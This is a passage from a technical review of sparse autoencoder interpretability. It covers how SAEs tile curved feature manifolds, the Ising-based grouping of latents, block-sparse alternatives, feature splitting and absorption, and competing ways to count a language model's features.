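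For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. No third latent can fit in the plane under this limit, because even three evenly spaced lines are 60° apart, a similarity of 0.5. The theorem's assumptions therefore rule out tiling. The theorem describes what a suitable dictionary allows, but doesn't show that training would find one. A trained SAE also selects all its latents in a single step, so it may do worse than the idealised procedure.

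### A test with known manifolds

To see which of the three occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds of eight kinds: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise.

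They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once. To score how well an SAE captured a manifold, they switched off all but the few latents whose directions best matched it and measured how much of the manifold's contribution remained.

The SAE captured manifolds best when about four latents were active. With fewer, it shared latents between unrelated manifolds and broke each manifold into pieces. With many more, it showed dilution, using redundant latents for every point.

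The peak at four active latents is puzzling because it allows only one latent per manifold. The manifolds need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so fully capturing four of them takes about ten active latents. The researchers' other measure, based on which latents are active together, separated the manifolds most cleanly at about 8 to 16 active latents, which fits that estimate better. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that a best level of sparsity exists than that the best level is four.

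### What happens in Llama

The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations, testing them on concepts including colour, temperature, age, weekdays and years.

None of the designs achieved compact capture. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as the researchers allowed more latents to contribute, even well beyond the number of dimensions needed to contain it. They concluded that real SAEs are in the dilution regime.

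Individual latents covered local regions, as the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. The SAEs split years in two ways at once, with some latents active for a particular final digit, and so every ten years, and others active for a particular decade. The boundaries between latents also depended on the SAE's design. In the weekday plots, SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest latents divided the space by angle, while those trained with a penalty on the latents' total strength divided it along straight lines.

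If Llama treats the weekdays as seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, one latent per day could be a faithful description. Tiling is more plausibly a distortion for temperature or colour, whose values vary continuously.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

If an SAE has split a family, researchers can try to reassemble it by grouping latents. Engels and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their directions and found the weekday and month circles. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can't work in general, because latents that capture a plane may be at right angles, and latents on opposite sides of a tiled circle point in opposite directions.

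They used the pattern of activity instead. Their method borrows the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of states is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once the states of all the other latents are known. With only two latents and both h values at zero, a coupling of 1 makes matching states e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as differing ones.

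Accounting for the other latents matters because some correlations are indirect. Latents for "ski" and "blizzard" might often be active together only because each is often active with a latent for winter. A plain correlation would link the two directly, while the Ising model can represent the link as going through the winter latent.

The method then has three steps:

1. Fit the couplings to a record of which latents were active on each activation.
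2. Divide the latents into communities with strong couplings, ignoring the sign, so that both cooperation and exclusion count as evidence of a shared manifold.
3. Keep the communities whose activity lies mostly in a few dimensions.

To compare the Ising model with other measures, the researchers took the three most relevant latents for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active when another is) separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of direction and correlation between the latents' strengths failed to separate them. The test involved only nine latents, and the simpler co-activation measure did about as well as the Ising model. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on direction than for the Ising model in particular.

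The method recovered the temperature, colour and political bias families from one of the Llama SAEs without using labels. It also found a family nobody had been looking for, which ranks scientific statements by how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is. These examples show that the method can work, but not how often the communities it finds are meaningless.

Exclusion is also hard to detect for rare latents. Two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in 10,000 would both be active on only one token in 100 million, so never seeing them together is weak evidence that they belong to the same family.

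Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of regrouping a workaround. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that several such methods, including an Ising-style one, worked poorly on their SAEs for vision models. In an artificial test with 128 features, the best single latents recovered the features with an average R² of 0.36. Grouping latents by partial correlation, which also discounts indirect links, raised the average to 0.65, or to 0.59 when different features tended to occur together.

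### Making the unit a subspace

The alternative is to avoid the split during training. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single latents with blocks, each a small group of directions. Their block-sparse featurizers limit the number of active blocks but not the directions used within each one, so cutting a circle into arcs no longer makes the representation sparser. On artificial manifolds, their blocks reached an R² of 0.93–0.97, compared with 0.53 for an SAE.

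They also revisited the curve detectors in InceptionV1. One block was active for curves of every orientation, while each of the original neurons and Gorton's latents responded to only part of that range. Within the block, the first three harmonics of orientation explained 89% of the variation, so the block replaces a list of detectors with a single feature whose position changes with the curve's orientation.

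Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some manifolds still split even with blocks, usually between two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. This happened even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Making overlapping blocks compete during training raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. Both studies tested blocks on vision models, so it is still unknown how well blocks work on language.

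### Feature splitting and absorption

Researchers noticed that larger dictionaries split one latent into several before they connected this with curved families. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of increasing size on a one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting.

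The three base64 latents marked real differences between strings. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that encode readable text. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would eventually reach a set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. But splitting would also occur if the latents covered a continuous manifold. A larger dictionary would cut the same curve into shorter arcs, with no natural place to stop, so splitting alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

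Feature absorption has a different cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that seemed to detect words starting with S. It didn't activate on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. The "short" latent's direction included a small component for "starts with S". When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

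Absorption lets an SAE use one latent instead of two. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can put both facts into one direction. In a toy test with four features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

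Absorption comes from a hierarchy, in which one feature implies another. Neighbouring days on a circle aren't related this way, since Tuesday doesn't imply Monday. But every Tuesday is a day of the week, so a general day-of-the-week latent could fail to fire on some days that more specific latents cover. The same family can therefore show both tiling and absorption.

### Unstable dictionaries, weak steering and partial labels

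Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains three common complaints about SAEs, but the evidence for the three is uneven.

One complaint about SAEs is that different ones learn different latents from the same model. Tiling would cause this because a circle has no natural starting point. If two SAEs each cover a circle with four evenly spaced latents, and one set is turned by 45°, no latent in one has a similarity above 0.71 with any in the other, yet both sets describe the same circle. The researchers tested this explanation by comparing SAEs of different designs. The latents' directions matched poorly, but their patterns of activity matched well on activations from a single manifold. This supports the explanation, although the researchers did not compare repeated runs of one design.

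Another complaint is that changing one latent often has a weak or erratic effect on the model's output. If a latent covers only a short arc, strengthening it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. This explanation hasn't been tested directly. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that steering along a curve between two days works better than steering in a straight line, but they didn't use SAE latents. A direct test would compare steering with one latent to steering with the whole group that tiles the same manifold.

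The third complaint is about automatic labels, which usually describe one latent at a time from the texts that activate it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of two latents on Llama's temperature curve, labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each label is accurate for its own stretch of the curve, but neither indicates that the latent is part of a temperature scale. The example is persuasive, but no one has measured whether labelling whole groups gives better descriptions. There is firmer evidence that absorption makes labels misleading, because Chanin and colleagues measured how often a first-letter latent fails to activate on words that fit its label.

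## What families imply for counting features

When researchers ask how many features a model has, they usually quote the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If the SAE splits families, this number depends partly on how finely it splits them. A better tool wouldn't fully settle the question, because there would still be several things to count. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven quantities that researchers use when they discuss a network's capacity.

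### Four counts for the months

Suppose a model represents the months as twelve evenly spaced directions in a plane. There are at least four reasonable answers to how many features these are.

| What we count | Number for the months | What the count is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 | Auditing what the model represents |
| Dimensions | 2 | Measuring storage |
| Families | 1 | Measuring the length of a description |
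| Latents | Depends on the dictionary | Comparing dictionaries |

An audit has to count the individual members of a feature family. For example, checking whether a model distinguishes November from December requires a direction for each month. For a continuous family, this count has no limit. As Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, treating every direction in a multi-dimensional feature as a separate feature would give infinitely many features. An audit of temperatures would therefore have to choose a resolution, such as whole degrees.

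For storage, dimensions matter more than members. A standard measure gives each feature a share of a dimension,

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum includes the feature itself. For twelve unit vectors around a circle, the sum is 6, so each month takes up a sixth of a dimension and all twelve take up two. The months in real models also have weaker waves, such as the one that bends the circle into a saddle. Including that wave gives three dimensions, and including all of them gives up to eleven.

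The number of families matters for description length, which is how much it takes to specify the features. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, twelve separate vectors for the months contain 49,152 numbers. A circle needs only two vectors, or 8,192 numbers, and the rule that each month is 30° after the last. The saving is larger for bigger families. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix describes GPT-J's numbers from 0 to 99 with nine vectors instead of a hundred. The shorter description is less exact, since the helix had only 86% of the effect of the full activation on addition problems.

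The number of latents says the least about the model, because an SAE can cover the same circle with four latents or with dozens.

### A million features or ten thousand

The counts differ much more when a family combines two lists. Suppose a model knows 10,000 concepts in each of 100 languages. If every word has its own unrelated direction, there are 1,000,000 features. If each language instead adds a constant offset to a shared concept vector, the model needs only 10,000 concept vectors and 100 language vectors, or 10,100 in total. Adding another language would take one more vector instead of 10,000.

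Rotated copies fall between these cases. The model still uses a million directions, one for each word in each language. But a description needs only the 10,000 concept vectors in one language and a rotation for each of the other 99. Similarly, one description covers all ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, although each detector is a separate neuron.

The rotations themselves can take many numbers to describe. In 4,096 dimensions, a general rotation takes as many numbers as about 2,048 vectors. The table uses this figure for the total.

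| Arrangement | Directions in use | Length of the description, in vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rotated copies | 1,000,000 | About 213,000 |
| Concepts plus offsets | 10,100 | 10,100 |

For a language with fewer than about 2,048 concepts, a list of the vectors would be shorter than a description of a general rotation. A rotation confined to a small subspace would have a much shorter description than a general one.

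The 10,100 figure assumes the offsets are exact. In the translation model NLLB-200, constant offsets left nearly 30% of the variation unexplained for single words. Describing that remainder for every word would again take a million vectors, though smaller ones. A count of features should therefore be reported with the share of variation the features explain.

### Twelve million latents and a billion features

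The best-known large counts come from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model in early 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on its middle layer. Dead latents, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the next and 65% of the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working latents.

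Many concepts had no latent even among those 12 million. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, common words were much more likely to have latents. A concept had about an even chance of having its own latent if its frequency in the text was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

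Later that year, Olah estimated how many features were missing. He started from an SAE with 13 million features, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude can also give information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and he assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. This suggested at least a hundred times as many features, or over a billion. He called these rare features "dark matter" because researchers might never be able to observe most of them directly.

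This estimate is based on what the model has learned, not on measured activations. It assumes a separate feature for each place the model has learned about. Templeton and colleagues also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, but they questioned whether "all the features" was the right way to frame the problem.

### Whether a billion features would fit

Storage alone doesn't rule out a billion features. By Garg and colleagues' figure, storing m linearly readable features with at most k active takes about k² log m dimensions, which grows only slowly with m. Going from 13 million features to 1.3 billion increases log m by 28%. In the language example, going from 10,100 directions to a million increases log m by half.

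The number of active features, k, matters far more than the total number, m. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. If k is 300 and m is 12 million, the k² log m dimensions used for linear reading come to about 1.5 million, far more than language models have. Garg and colleagues proved that linear reading can't do much better than this, while non-linear reading needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, or roughly 3,200. Both formulas leave out constants, so the figures show only the rough size of the difference. The linear requirement is also stricter than a real model needs, because it covers every combination of 300 features, including combinations that never occur in text.

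In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. If each is present 1% of the time, independently, a ReLU for each sign recovers about 99% of the variation in both, while the best linear reading recovers only 50%. Counting only the features a linear probe can read may therefore underestimate the number a model can use.

Families could reduce k. If the 300 active latents represented only 100 families, k² would be nine times smaller, although many of those families would need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues studied how many such families fit. They call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if no direction in one has a cosine similarity above δ with any direction in the other. For subspaces of q dimensions in a space of d dimensions, they proved that the largest possible number lies between

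(1/q)·exp(C₁dδ²/q²) and exp(C₂(d − q)δ² log(1/δ)),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Both limits grow exponentially with d, so a model can store a very large number of planes as well as lines. But the gap between them is enormous. Replacing lines with planes divides the exponent of the lower limit by four and barely changes the upper one.

If the true number is close to the lower limit, training strongly favors giving each feature as few dimensions as possible. That would fit with Engels and colleagues finding few circles, though their result isn't evidence that the limit is tight. The bounds also assume that every feature has q dimensions, so a model with mostly single directions and a few planes would lose much less capacity.

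### How families change the estimate

Families could make Olah's estimate too high. A model doesn't need a feature for every street intersection if it can combine features for the two streets. A hundred streets can form 4,950 pairs, but a hundred features would be enough to identify any pair. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about New York City, which a model could specify by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". A model could also place coffee shops on a shared map, using a few coordinates for each shop's location. The map wouldn't include other facts about a shop, such as its name, so it would replace only some of the missing features.

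The starting figure of 13 million may also be too high. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest of Templeton and colleagues' SAEs split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the eleven divide up one family, counting them separately overstates the number of families. But not all the growth came from splitting. The two larger SAEs had a group of latents for earthquakes that seemed to have no counterpart in the smallest.

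Families could also mean that the estimate is too low. If latents are concentrated on a few common families, 13 million latents represent fewer than 13 million features, and more features remain unseen. Larger dictionaries would then find new features more slowly than their size suggests, and Michaud and colleagues calculated the size of this slowdown.

### How an SAE divides its latents

Michaud and colleagues adapted a theory of how neural networks improve with size. They treat an SAE as a budget of N latents to divide among features. Feature i is present in a fraction pᵢ of activations, and the SAE assigns nᵢ latents to it. If L(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when the feature is present, training has to minimise

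Σ pᵢL(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N.

An SAE needs only one latent for a feature with a single direction. If all features were like this, an SAE with N latents would find the N most common features. But with a curved family, more latents can keep reducing the loss by tiling the family more finely.

The researchers assumed that all features follow two power laws. Frequencies fall as pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), where i is the feature's rank from most to least common, and the loss on each feature falls as L(n) ∝ n^−β. A larger α means that rare features are much rarer than common ones, and a larger β means that tiling reduces the loss faster. The number of features found, D, then follows in four steps:

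1. At the best division, adding one latent reduces the total loss by the same amount for every feature the SAE has found. The quantity pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β) is therefore the same for all of them.
2. Solving for nᵢ gives nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).
3. The rarest feature found has about one latent, so nᵢ ≈ (D/i)^γ.
4. Adding up the latents gives N ≈ D^γ · Σ i^−γ, where the sum runs from 1 to D.

If β is less than α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum in step 4 approaches a fixed number. N is then proportional to D^γ, which means that

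D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

If β is greater than α, the sum keeps growing and D is proportional to N. In that case, families use up extra latents, but multiplying the number of latents by ten still multiplies the number of features found by ten.

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73, so using ten times as many latents yields only about 5.4 times as many features. In a large dictionary, the most common feature alone takes up about 30% of the latents. Finding a hundred times as many features, as in Olah's estimate, would require about 530 times as many latents.

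One family can be enough to cause this problem. In a separate simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a curved family and gave all the others a single direction, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the one family. This happens because rare features affect the loss so little. With these frequencies, the three-millionth feature is about five billion times rarer than the first, so a tiny improvement on the first reduces the loss more than finding another rare one.

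The calculation assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The researchers acknowledge that feature absorption and superposition break these assumptions.

### Whether real SAEs lose latents to families

The strongest reply is Michaud and colleagues' own finding that SAEs stop adding latents to a manifold early when its points vary in distance from the origin. If real families behave like this, an SAE would use about four latents for a circle and the rest for other features. The number of latents would still overstate the number of families, but larger SAEs would learn new features at the normal rate.

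Without the variation in length, some families could absorb a very large number of latents. The loss on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β at about 0.05. The researchers note that earlier measurements would put α between 0.07 and 0.34 if the features correspond to the units that explain how language models improve with size. With β at 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold would multiply the number of features found by 9.6 if α is 0.07 and by 6.1 if α is 0.34.

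Michaud and colleagues' other estimate of α is less convincing. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the latents' activation frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative. Tiling and absorption also change how often latents are active, so we can't infer much about the features from these slopes.

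The frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet also doesn't show whether families are absorbing most of the new latents. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as N^−(1+min(α, β)). Templeton and colleagues found that it fell roughly as 1/N, so the smaller exponent must be close to zero. If that exponent is α, the SAEs are finding features at the normal rate, but if it is β, families are absorbing most of the new latents.

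The results of a larger study are similarly ambiguous. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It measured how quickly each layer's reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, and estimated the curvature of the activations and their intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which they vary locally. The error fell more slowly in more curved layers, and in the 9B model curvature alone explained 93% of the differences in this rate between layers.

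Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds to separate the effects of curvature and dimension. Higher dimension mainly slowed the improvement from adding latents, while higher curvature mainly increased the error that remained with the largest dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. This is good evidence that geometry affects how SAEs scale, but the study measured error, not the number of features found. The Gemma results are also limited because most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, and larger SAEs had different training budgets.

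We can't tell from the error how many features an SAE has found, because different values of α and β can give the same curve. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the loss falls with the number of latents N as N^(−α) if α is smaller than β, and as N^(−β) if β is smaller. Earlier work on one layer of GPT-4 measured an exponent of 0.181. If this is α, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds ten times as many features. If it is β and α is 0.5, the larger SAE finds 6.1 times as many. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to count how many new concepts appear as an SAE grows, and how many of the new latents only divide up families it already covers.

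### Counting subspaces instead of latents

Researchers can also check a count by repeating the training and seeing whether the count stays the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. The SAEs differed only in their random starting points. The researchers counted two latents from different SAEs as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

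About 52% of the latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5% of them. Most of the text-prediction and reconstruction performance depended on the stable latents. The unstable ones often responded to fragments of spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. The stable group almost disappeared on a GPT-2 with random weights, so these latents seem to reflect something the model learned in training.

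The unstable latents were more consistent as a group than individually. The directions that best summarised them in one SAE also summarised them well in the others. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. They tested this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. The latents for the plane changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned was partly reproducible.

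For features like these, the number of dimensions is a more reliable count than the number of latents, but it is still a poor estimate of the number of families. In GPT-2, the unstable latents together had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the activation space, far too large for one circle or curve. Simple circles are also unlikely to explain the instability, because two sets of four evenly spaced latents on the same circle would pass the matching test even with one set rotated 45° from the other.

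The proportions also depend on the type of SAE. An older design that penalises the total strength of the latents had less than 1% unstable latents, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. In the main design, longer training reduced the unstable share, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.
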